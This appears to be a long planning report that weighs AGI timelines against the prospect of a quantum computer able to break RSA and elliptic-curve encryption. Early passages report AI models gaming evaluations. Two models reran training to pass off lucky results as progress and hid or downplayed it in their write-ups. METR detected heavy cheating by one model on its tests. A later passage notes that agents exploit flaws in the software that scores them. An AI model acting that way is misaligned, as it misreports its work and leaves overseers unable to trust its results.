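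On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of running time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would look like progress. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its repeats out.

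Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short of it. The same was true of Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the full text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

The test was severe because it compared the models' work with a published success. Most human ideas fail, so a capable human researcher with the same budget might well have found nothing as good. The test also covered only one method, which is a small sample, and Owen and Bye think that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The result is consistent with METR's, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments could double a research team's pace without being able to replace the team. But the 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher requires AI to replace the team, and the models that Epoch AI tested were a long way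 from that.

### Reliability, unwritten knowledge and physical work

An AI that usually gets each step right can still be unfit for a long job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. Small gains in reliability therefore matter more as jobs get longer.

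High benchmark scores have not carried over to real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that score highest on its index. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) put AI's failure rate on remote freelance projects above 95%. Naam attributes such gaps to benchmark makers choosing tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

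Cheating makes reliability harder to achieve and to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), the length of task that Sol could complete half the time was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

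Like AI, people make mistakes, and organisations catch many of them with checklists and second opinions. AI is cheap enough for a developer to run several copies and compare their answers. This works well against random errors but less well against cheating, because copies of the same model are likely to cheat in the same way. Still, developers have a strong commercial reason to make AI more reliable, and the length of tasks it can complete has grown fast enough to make a twenty-year wait look unlikely.

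Unwritten knowledge is a harder problem. Narayanan expects people to hand over to AI any task they understand well enough to specify, and to keep the essential but hard-to-define work in between. A ship's engineer who notices that a pump sounds wrong is using knowledge that may not be in any manual. Models do learn many things that nobody wrote down as rules, such as the tone of a tactful letter, because their training text contains millions of examples, but nobody has recorded a comparable number of failing pumps.

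Physical work has the same shortage of examples, and it also needs machines. Software can attempt millions of coding problems in parallel, but a robot learning to repair gearboxes needs gearboxes, a workshop and time. Simulation can replace some of this practice, and better AI should help engineers design better robots. How much this delays AGI depends on how much physical work the definition covers. If AGI means mainly office work, it could arrive with hardly any robots, but HLMI could not, because it also covers physical work.

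### Would AI spread like electricity?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should think of AI as they do of electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. They do not mean that its effects will be small, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. But the comparison with electricity implies a delay of decades, because organisations have to rearrange their work around such a technology.

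Several studies fit this view. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group did more and better work with GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Researchers in Denmark found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. However, these studies concern models that are now several generations old, and Sarma and colleagues also set out the opposite case. Unlike an electric motor, a system as capable as a good employee could learn on the job and help its employer to reorganise. Competition would also push organisations to adopt it. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has up to 2 million users a week, in a department where perhaps 80,000 people used AI before, though using a chatbot every week is a much smaller change than reorganising a headquarters around one.

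Slow diffusion would delay the fielding of AGI far more than its arrival, but it could also delay arrival indirectly. If companies adopt AI slowly, developers earn less and have less to spend on the next model, and they learn less about the untidy work that benchmarks leave out. Ministries have reason to care about diffusion as well as arrival, because the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that the countries that gained power in past technological revolutions were those that spread a technology widely, which were not always those that pioneered it.

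### A deliberate slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind backed the call. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, rejected it. On 23 September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital official, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" and that the United States had to keep its lead over China. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place.

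Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The argument against a pause is that a rival might not stop. Stanley was speaking for a department that would have to face that rival, so defence ministries are likely to be among the last to accept a slowdown unless China accepts it too.

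A voluntary slowdown might barely delay AGI. METR found that Anthropic was moving at about twice its old pace in the same weeks that Amodei was calling for restraint. If every leading company now halved its speed, the industry would return to roughly its 2024 and 2025 pace, which was fast enough that many forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier.

A treaty between the United States and China could do much more. It would need inspections, and it would probably have to become stricter over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. A limit on the size of data centres that was strict enough in 2028 might be too loose by 2035. Neither government has agreed to anything like this.

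### Money, power and chips

Sarma and colleagues put the combined spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta on AI infrastructure in 2025 at more than $300 billion, while the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. Today's spending shows that the companies take AGI seriously, but they may also be spending because they fear falling behind one another. If sales disappoint, investors could withdraw quickly.

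Investors cannot keep funding the present growth in AI training for long. Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion today, the computing used per run grows fourfold a year, and a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years. The cost of a run then rises about 2.8-fold a year and within nine years passes $10 trillion, more than any country except the United States and China produces in a year. Growth in computing will therefore have to slow, probably by the early 2030s, unless AI is by then adding an enormous amount to the world's income.

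The chance of AGI may not be spread evenly over the planning window. If computing growth is the main cause of progress, AGI is more likely to arrive in the next ten years than in the following ten, and its absence by the mid-2030s would be a reason for planners to push their estimates back a long way. Better methods could still keep progress going if computing growth slows. Anthropic's recent acceleration, for example, did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training.

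Electricity also limits how fast data centres can be built, since power stations and transmission lines take years to complete. The supply of chips could be cut off more suddenly. Most of the world's advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims and might one day blockade or invade. Chips already in data centres would keep working, but companies could not add to or replace them until new factories opened elsewhere, which would take years. A government at war might also seize the remaining chips for military AI, so a war could speed up military uses while slowing AI in general.

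### Which obstacles could last until 2046?

| Obstacle | Plausible delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods lack an essential idea | Twenty years or more | Nobody can schedule a discovery |
| Robots too costly or clumsy for most physical work | Ten to twenty years or more, if the definition includes physical work | Practice and manufacturing are slow |
| A treaty that the United States and China enforce | As long as it holds | Rivals need to trust inspections |
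| A voluntary slowdown by companies | One to three years | Each company fears losing its place |
| A financial crash | Two to five years | Existing chips and methods survive it |
| Shortages of power | Two to five years | Builders can catch up |
| War over Taiwan | Five to ten years | New factories are slow to build |
| Unreliable models | A few years, possibly ten | Developers are already making progress |

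The durations are rough judgements, and the one for a missing idea is the hardest to estimate because there may be no missing idea. They can be checked against how much progress would have to slow to delay AGI past 2046. Going from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires between seven and eight doublings. METR's long-run trend is one doubling every seven months, so this would take a little over four years. To miss the end of 2046, the doubling time would have to stretch to nearly three years, almost five times as long. That could happen if growth in computing stalls and no better method replaces it. An AI that completes year-long software projects half the time would still fall short of AGI, so the comparison leaves out some of the progress needed.

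A short delay would only modestly lower the chance of AGI arriving by 2046. The latest AI Impacts survey implies about a 57% chance of HLMI by the end of that year. If a war or a crash pushed every possible arrival date back by five years, the chance would fall to a little under 50%. The effect on a particular forecast depends on its date. A ten-year delay would move a 2030 arrival to 2040, still inside the window, but a three-year delay would move a 2044 arrival to 2047.

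Planners also should not add the delays in the table together. A war over Taiwan would probably cause a financial crash and a chip shortage at once, so the delays from each would largely overlap.

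## Could a code-breaking quantum computer be built by 2046?

Nothing in known physics rules out a code-breaking quantum computer by 2046, and estimates of how large it would need to be keep falling. In 2012, a leading estimate for breaking a standard encryption key was a billion physical qubits. By 2025 it was under a million. The best machines of late 2026 calculate with roughly 100 to 500. The gap is so wide mainly because qubits make errors, and a code-breaking machine would use nearly all its qubits to protect a small number of useful ones.

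### How a repeating pattern gives away a key

In RSA, one of the two public-key systems in wide use, each user publishes a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages. Shor discovered that the primes can be found by working out how often a certain sequence repeats.

For *N* = 21, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1 when divided by 21, and this list repeats every six steps. The third number, halfway through the list, is 8, and the numbers on either side of it are 7 and 9. The largest factor that 7 shares with 21 is 7, and the largest that 9 shares with 21 is 3, and these are the secret primes. The method works because 2⁶ − 1 is a multiple of 21 and equals (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), so each prime must divide one of those two brackets. Some starting numbers fail, but at least half succeed, as Gidney and Ekerå (2019)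 explain in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*.

For a 617-digit *N* (2,048 bits, the common RSA-2048 size), the sequence is far too long for an ordinary computer to list until it repeats. A quantum computer puts its qubits into a blend of all the exponents and calculates the remainder for each. Reading the qubits then would yield one random exponent, so the machine first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except at values related to the length of the repeat. An ordinary computer can then work out the length from what the machine reads. Ekerå, whose affiliations include the Swedish Armed Forces, helped to develop a variant that finds the sum of the two primes. Their product is already public, so school algebra gives the primes.

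Elliptic-curve encryption, the newer system, works by adding points on a curve. The public key *Q* is a known point *P* added to itself *k* times, and *k* is the secret. A quantum computer calculates *a* × *P* + *b* × *Q* for a blend of all pairs (*a*, *b*). The result is the same whenever *a* goes up by *k* and *b* goes down by 1, and this repeating pattern reveals *k*. Elliptic-curve keys are usually 256 bits long, about an eighth the length of RSA keys, so they are easier for a quantum computer to break, even though they are at least as hard for an ordinary one.

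Arithmetic makes up nearly all of the computation in both attacks. Researchers measure it by counting Toffoli gates, operations that flip one qubit only if two others are both 1. Gidney and Ekerå's method for breaking RSA-2048 needs about 2.7 billion of them.

### Making a reliable qubit out of noisy ones

Good physical qubits make roughly one error per thousand operations. At that rate, a run of 10,000 operations would finish without an error about once in 22,000 attempts, and breaking an RSA key takes billions of operations.

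Engineers can protect an ordinary bit by storing several copies and taking a majority vote. Quantum physics does not allow anyone to copy an unknown quantum state, and reading a qubit destroys its blend. Error-correcting codes get round both obstacles by spreading one logical qubit across many physical ones and checking only whether groups of neighbouring qubits are consistent with one another. In the surface code, the best-understood scheme, about half the qubits in a square patch hold the data and the rest repeatedly carry out the checks. A change in a check's result means something nearby has gone wrong, but reveals nothing about the stored value. The decoder, a program on an ordinary computer, works out the most likely errors from the pattern of changes.

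The size of a patch is its distance, *d*, the number of errors that have to line up to alter the stored value unnoticed. A patch contains *d*² data qubits and *d*² − 1 check qubits. Enlarging it helps only if the physical error rate, *p*, is below a threshold of about 1%. Above that, the extra qubits add errors faster than the checks can catch them. A common rule of thumb for the logical error rate in each round of checks is:

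logical error rate = 0.1 × (*p* / 0.01)^((*d* + 1) / 2)

With *p* = 0.001, the bracket equals one-tenth, so every increase of two in *d* makes errors ten times rarer. A target error rate of 10⁻¹² requires (*d* + 1) / 2 to be 11, which gives *d* = 21 and a patch of 441 + 440 = 881 physical qubits. Recent designs for breaking RSA-2048 use about 1,400 logical qubits. At 881 physical qubits each, that comes to about 1.2 million physical qubits.

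That calculation uses too loose a target. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) describes a machine with up to 1,600 logical qubits, counting workspace, that runs for 12 hours at a million rounds a second. Every qubit could fail in every round, so the run has about 69 trillion chances of failure. The table applies the rule of thumb to that run.

| Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical error rate per round | Errors expected in the run |
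|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 10⁻³ | 69 billion |
| 11 | 241 | 10⁻⁷ | 6.9 million |
| 21 | 881 | 10⁻¹² | 69 |
| 25 | 1,249 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.7 |
| 27 | 1,457 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.07 |

Gidney therefore aims for a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, which gives each run a 93% chance of finishing without a logical error. Gidney projects that a code distance of 25 is enough for this. The rule of thumb gives 10⁻¹⁴ at that distance, so its constants are somewhat pessimistic at this size. Gidney also leaves space around each patch, which raises the total to 1,352 physical qubits per patch.

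The sum also leaves out the equipment for Toffoli gates. The surface code cannot perform these gates directly, so the machine has to prepare "magic states" in separate areas, called factories, and use one up for each gate. The factories and their workspace take about 170,000 physical qubits. If every logical qubit were in an ordinary patch, the whole machine would need about 2.1 million physical qubits.

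Gidney reduces the total to 897,864 physical qubits by storing idle logical qubits more densely. About 1,280 logical qubits are idle at any moment, and an extra layer of checks across many patches lets the machine store each one in 430 physical qubits. The simple sum comes close to the published figure partly by luck, because its loose target and missing factories lower the estimate by roughly as much as ignoring dense storage raises it. Both calculations assume that errors occur independently. A disturbance that hit a whole block of neighbouring qubits at once could cause errors that even a large patch couldn't correct.

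### From twenty million qubits to ten thousand

The 2012 estimate of a billion qubits assumed an error rate of 0.1% and a million rounds a second. Gidney and Ekerå kept those assumptions in 2019, along with a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, and reached 20 million qubits and eight hours. Gidney's 2025 design also keeps them. Under much the same hardware assumptions, the requirement fell about a thousandfold in 13 years, to about a million qubits, halving about every 16 months.

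The fall in 2025 came mostly from a new kind of arithmetic. Researchers had thought that factoring a 2,048-bit number required a quantum register at least 2,048 qubits wide. In 2024, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher showed how to calculate with thousands of small primes instead and keep only an approximate total. Their method used far fewer logical qubits but two trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney then cut the gate count to about 6.5 billion.

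In March 2026, Google's quantum team estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take about 90 million Toffoli gates on a machine with 1,200 logical qubits, or 70 million on one with 1,450 (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). On superconducting hardware like Google's, either version would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and run in 18 to 23 minutes. About half the calculation does not depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the key. The team kept the circuits secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a claim is true without revealing the details.

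In the same month, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a machine made of single atoms that lasers hold in place and move around. Because the lasers can bring any two atoms together, the machine can use denser codes than the surface code, including one that encodes 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 physical ones. All nine team members are affiliated with the company Oratomic, so they have an interest in the design looking practical.

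| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Run time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors, 1 microsecond per round |
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256-bit | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | The same |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256-bit | About 12,000 | 264 days | Movable atoms, just under 0.1% errors, 1 millisecond per round |
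| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256-bit | About 26,000 | 10 days | The same, with many gates in parallel |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | The same, with many gates in parallel |

The "10,000" in the atom paper's title applies to the slowest versions of the machine. By the paper's timings, the smallest version, with 9,739 atoms, would take about two and a half years to break one elliptic-curve key. A version with about 13,000 atoms could break RSA-2048, but running the required 6.5 billion Toffoli gates at roughly an eighth of a second each would take about 27 years, longer than the twenty-year planning window.

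### What the smaller machines give up

Designs that use fewer qubits usually take longer to run. Gidney and Ekerå's design uses about 5.9 million qubit-days (the number of qubits multiplied by the days they run), and Gidney's 2025 design uses about 4.5 million. The 2025 design needs a twentieth of the qubits but runs for about five days instead of eight hours, so the total fell by only a quarter. Google's elliptic-curve attack uses about 8,000 qubit-days, which makes this newer, more compact encryption by far the easier target.

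What an attacker could do depends on how long each key takes to break. Babbush and colleagues distinguish fast-clock machines, such as those made from superconducting circuits or light, from slow-clock machines made from atoms or ions, whose basic operations take 100 to 1,000 times as long. A slow-clock machine that took 264 days per key could break about 27 keys in twenty years. That would be enough to attack a signing key that a ministry uses for a decade, but not to read a large archive in which every conversation had its own key.

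Other savings depend on hardware that is harder to build. Under the 2019 assumptions, Gidney could see no way to cut the qubit count by another factor of ten. Nine months later, Webster and colleagues published Pinnacle, a design that would break RSA-2048 in a month with about 98,000 superconducting qubits. It changes the assumptions by requiring each qubit to connect to ten others, some far away, whereas Google's chips connect each qubit to four neighbours. Babbush and colleagues point out that Pinnacle's codes also lack efficient decoders, and they consider a flat chip with half a million qubits the likelier route. They work for a company that builds flat chips, but their technical objection is sound, since extra wiring can raise the error rate that the design depends on.

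*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of quantum error, so the error-correcting code has less to correct. The estimate depends on engineers being able to make tens of thousands of them work as well as the design requires. Planners should therefore give more weight to estimates that assume ordinary hardware. As of the end of 2026, those put the requirement at about half a million qubits for elliptic curves and just under a million for RSA.

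### The best machines at the end of 2026

The strongest recent result on error correction comes from Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit computer, whose qubits are trapped ions (electrically charged atoms). In October 2026 Quantinuum used 37 of these physical qubits to store one logical qubit, with about five uncorrected errors per million rounds of error correction. Hughes's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (2026) gives 772 per million for Google's 105-qubit Willow chip. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* reports that errors on Helios fell about twelvefold with each step up in code size.

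That twelvefold factor is good evidence that error correction improves with size as the theory predicts. Seven more steps at the same rate would bring errors below one in a trillion, with 331 physical qubits for each logical one. This agrees with Quantinuum's projection of 100 such logical qubits from about 30,000 physical ones. But the record is for memory, in which the machine only stores a qubit. When Helios carried out a simple operation between two logical qubits, it made about seven errors per 100,000 operations, more than ten times the rate for memory.

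Counts of logical qubits are hard to compare because companies protect the qubits to very different degrees. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 neutral atoms, but Ivezic (2026) points out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that its code can detect errors but not repair them. Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits with 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), the researchers did not show that the full computation was fault-tolerant, meaning that no single fault could spoil the result. IBM has reached up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard operations", but OKdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits* notes that neither IBM nor its partners define that term precisely.

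Neutral-atom machines lead in number of qubits. Researchers have performed fault-tolerant operations on up to about 500 atoms and have trapped 6,100 without computing with them. They first ran digital circuits on such machines only in 2022.

| Measure | Best shown by late 2026 | Needed to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits calculating together | About 500 (atoms), about 100 (ions or superconducting chips) | 12,000 to 26,000 (atoms), up to 500,000 (superconducting chips) |
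| Logical qubits | Up to 70, with varying protection | About 1,200 |
| Hard operations in one calculation | 438 | 70 to 90 million |
| Logical error rate per round | 5 in a million, for one stored qubit | About 1 in 100 billion, for the whole memory |

To close these gaps in twenty years, the number of superconducting qubits would have to double about every 20 months, from about 100 to 500,000. The number of atoms would have to double about every three and a half years, from 500 to 26,000. Neither pace is outlandish. The largest gap is in the number of hard operations a machine can perform. The US Department of Energy is offering prizes of up to $215 million for reaching 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by the end of 2028. An elliptic-curve attack would need about 700 to 900 times that many hard operations.

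### The engineering that remains

Engineers have demonstrated most of the necessary parts separately, and the main task left is to make them work together at scale. For machines that use atoms as qubits, Cain and colleagues list these parts as large arrays, low error rates, reloading of lost atoms and a full set of error-corrected operations. Nobody has yet combined them in one machine with thousands of qubits.

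Building a large quantum computer is hard partly because errors have to stay low as the machine grows. So far, physicists have achieved accurate gates between atoms only in regions of a few hundred atoms, because the gates need intense laser light. Cain and colleagues note that today's lasers are in use only about 0.1% of the time, so sweeping the beam across the array could in principle let one laser serve up to a thousand times as many atoms. On superconducting chips, every qubit needs control signals and deep cooling, and half a million qubits would probably have to be spread over many linked chips.

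Speed is a problem mainly for atoms and ions. The atom design assumes a round of checks every millisecond, but recent experiments took several milliseconds, and at that speed each estimate in the table would be proportionally longer. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), which describes a design linking six processors and a memory, identifies measurement as a major bottleneck. Reading an atom gently enough to reuse it takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. A quick reading takes about 20 microseconds, but the machine then needs about a millisecond to cool or replace the atom.

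Making magic states quickly enough is a further hurdle for a fast attack. To run 70 million Toffoli gates in nine minutes, a machine has to make about half a million high-quality magic states a second. Babbush and colleagues calculate that making them at this rate would occupy 25,000 physical qubits on a fast-clock machine but 2.5 million on a slow-clock one.

Gidney also assumes that the control system can read the checks, use a decoder to find the errors and respond within 10 microseconds, throughout an attack lasting about five days. If the decoder falls behind, a backlog builds up and the calculation stalls. The machine also has to stay calibrated through about nine runs of 12 hours each. No error-corrected computer has yet run a calculation of anything like that length, and today's experiments are too short to reveal a fault that appears once a day.

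Solving these problems does not require a new scientific principle. The case for caution is that forecasters have tended to expect new physical technologies too soon, and that some source of error may appear only at large scale. The case for optimism is that superconducting circuits, ions, atoms, light and silicon would all have to fail for the whole effort to fail. On this evidence, a machine able to break elliptic-curve keys by 2046 looks more likely than not. Official evaluators' evidence on particular machines and dates could change this engineering judgement.

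### How AI is shortening the path

AI has so far done more to reduce what a code-breaking quantum computer needs than to build one. The clearest case is a public contest to design a circuit for adding points on an elliptic curve, the slowest step in the attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Google had withheld its own circuits but published its checking software, which the organisers used for the contest. More than 100 people took part with AI agents, and most had no background in quantum computing. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how they reduced the circuit's score, its logical qubits multiplied by its Toffoli gates, from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion by 26 July. Google's circuit scored 3 billion.

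The comparison overstates the contestants' lead because their circuit solved a slightly easier version of the problem. A circuit that would fit into the full attack scored just under 2 billion, still about a third better than Google's. Secrecy therefore protected Google's lead for about four months. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that an openly published design with resource requirements comparable to Google's had appeared even earlier, in June.

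AI has also improved the attack on RSA. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to redesign Gidney's method. Gidney's method looks up values in a table separately for each of about twenty thousand small primes, whereas the new circuits share each lookup among up to 24 primes. One version needs 0.98 billion Toffoli gates, compared with 6.4 billion for Gidney's, but 2,433 logical qubits, compared with 1,435. Another version, with different settings, needs fewer of both than Gidney's. Li and colleagues have not yet worked out how many physical qubits or days their circuits would need. The sub-billion versions use many more of the simpler gates for each Toffoli gate, so the saving in time may be smaller than the reduction in Toffoli gates.

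AI does well here, as in mathematics, because a computer can easily check the work. Ordinary computers cannot check an arbitrary quantum circuit with more than about 40 qubits. But the arithmetic circuits in Shor's algorithm turn each string of 0s and 1s into exactly one other string, so an ordinary computer can test them on sample inputs. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* that a circuit passing 10,240 random tests almost certainly fails on fewer than 1% of inputs.

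AI has also helped in other areas:

- **Circuits.** Researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and the atom-computer company QuEra used language models on eight design tasks. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase* reports savings in qubits and time of between four and more than 9,100 times.
- **Codes.** *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026) describes a language model that revises a search program while exact software measures each code it finds. In *Efficient Logic with Ultra-High-Rate Quantum Codes* (2026), AI supplied most of the proof strategies in one appendix, and people conceived the main ideas.
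- **Decoders.** Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaQubit, a neural network, made about 6% fewer errors than the most accurate conventional decoder on data from a Google chip. It was too slow to keep pace with a superconducting machine.
- **Hardware.** Anthropic's Claude wrote a controller that restored a QuEra laser system after faults in 695 of 700 trials, according to The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process*.

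The savings of thousands of times come from tasks that few people had tried to optimise. On RSA, where experts had worked for decades, AI cut the product of qubits and gates by a factor of three. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026) also warns that agents exploit flaws in the software that scores them, and that approximate circuits can end up tuned to their test inputs. The risk is smaller when the software picks new test inputs for every submission, as Khattar and colleagues' does.

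Building the machine is slower work for AI, because chips take months to make and laser systems need parts. Even so, better circuits reduce the number of qubits engineers have to build, and anyone, including a hostile state, can use a published circuit. AGI would probably speed up the physical engineering too. The arrival dates of the two technologies are therefore linked, and planners who assume AGI by 2035 but no code-breaking machine before 2060 would have to explain why such capable AI had helped so little.

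### Would quantum computers speed up AI?

There is much less evidence that quantum computers would help AI. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) proves that short quantum circuits can do certain prediction and generation tasks that language models with limited resources cannot. The proof does not show that anyone wants a model to do these tasks.

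Speed is the practical obstacle to training language models on a quantum computer. Google's half-million-qubit design would perform about 65,000 Toffoli gates a second, one after another, while a single AI chip does roughly a thousand trillion simple calculations a second. Training consists mostly of such calculations on enormous amounts of text, which a quantum computer would also have to load. That difference in speed would outweigh a modest quantum advantage.

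Quantum computers might help AI indirectly by simulating molecules and materials accurately enough to provide training data for scientific models, or by helping chemists find better materials for chips. These uses will arrive later than the first error-corrected machines. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) reports that AI reduced the computing resources needed for simulations relevant to fusion, photochemistry and drug metabolism by factors of 2.5 to 12, but that all of them still need far more than those first machines will offer.

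## When do experts and official evaluators expect useful quantum computers?

The evaluators who know most about companies' plans expect at least one company to build a useful quantum computer by 2033. In a survey, 26 experts gave a code-breaking machine an average chance of between 28% and 49% within ten years, and nearly all of them thought it at least about as likely as not within twenty. Governments and companies also name earlier dates, mostly 2028 and 2029, but these are targets for finishing machines that would be much too small to break codes.

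### How DARPA tests the companies

DARPA launched the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in mid-2024 to find out whether any approach to quantum computing can reach utility scale by 2033. A defence planner would ask nearly the same question, but DARPA can pay companies to show their designs to its own experts, who examine them in three stages. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), a call for new applicants, gives the length of each stage, and DARPA lists the companies active on 8 October 2026.

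| Stage | What DARPA examines | Length | Most a company can receive | Companies on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the idea for a machine is plausible | 6 months | $1 million | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | The research plan, its risks, and the prototypes that would reduce them | About 12 months | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
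| C | Whether the company can build the machine as designed, and whether it works | Varies, about 36 months | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

In Stage A, according to Stoutimore's *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (2025), systems engineers assess a concept under three headings: how the company works, what parts the machine has and how they fit together, and how people would use it. These headings are divided into 16 topics and then 50 criteria, each graded on a five-level scale from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds". Teams of physicists study specific technical points in depth, and other specialists estimate what the machine would be worth. By July 2025 the effort involved 293 experts, equivalent to about 138 full-time staff.

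DARPA does not rank the companies. In TechTarget's *DARPA quantum computing benchmark test seeks 'utility scale'*, Joe Altepeter, the initiative's first manager, called quantum computing "the Wild West" because rival designs have no common measure of success. A company's stage is therefore a poor guide to how advanced its technology is. Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached Stage C through an earlier pilot programme, and Google entered months after most of the others. Quantinuum, which holds the record for error correction, was still in Stage B.

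DARPA's evaluation seems to screen out some companies. Its *Stage B Selection* (2025) listed 11 companies but not Alice & Bob, Hewlett Packard Enterprise or Rigetti, which were all in Stage A that July. The October 2026 list omits them too. DARPA gives no reasons, and it also leaves out companies that are between contracts, so their absence does not prove that they failed.

DARPA has told applicants that it will generally measure computational value in dollars, and that it expects each company to explain how it would calculate the value of its own machine. This is the least exact part of the test. Unlike an error rate, which engineers can measure, the value of a better battery catalyst depends on guesses about markets and about how good ordinary computers will be by the time the machine is built.

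### "More likely than not" by 2033

DARPA has publicly expressed more confidence over time. In November 2025 it said only that several companies, one or none might succeed. In March, DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) quoted Micah Stoutimore, its new managing director, as saying that success by 2033 "now seems likely", although nobody could tell which team would achieve it. By October DARPA estimated that it was "more likely than not" that at least one company could build an industrially useful machine by 2033. DARPA reasons that the obstacles differ from one technology and company to the next.

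DARPA can expect at least one company to succeed even if it thinks each one will probably fail. If six companies each had an independent 11% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be just over 50%. With a 15% chance each, it would be 62%.

The weak point of the 62% estimate is its assumption that the six companies succeed or fail independently. If there were a 30% chance of some obstacle that would stop all six, the estimate would fall to 44%. A shortage of money could be such an obstacle, because DARPA will pay no more than half of a company's yearly development costs in Stage C, so every company depends on other funds. A shortage of profitable uses would be another. In its call for applicants, DARPA concedes that for most proposed uses nobody has finished a rigorous comparison with the best ordinary computers, and that many scientists and engineers think a utility-scale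 machine of conventional design is still decades away.

The American government is also not neutral. *Trump signs orders calling for powerful quantum computer, targeting 2028* (Bogage and Alper, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department planned to take $2 billion of equity stakes in nine quantum companies. Network World's *Federal quantum bet grows with DARPA's $125 million PsiQuantum award* reports that the award was DARPA's largest in quantum computing so far, and that PsiQuantum had also secured $100 million from the Commerce Department. DARPA's testers work under conflict-of-interest rules and have seen far more private data than anyone else who has published an opinion. But outsiders learn mainly which companies advance, so they must take the reasoning largely on trust.

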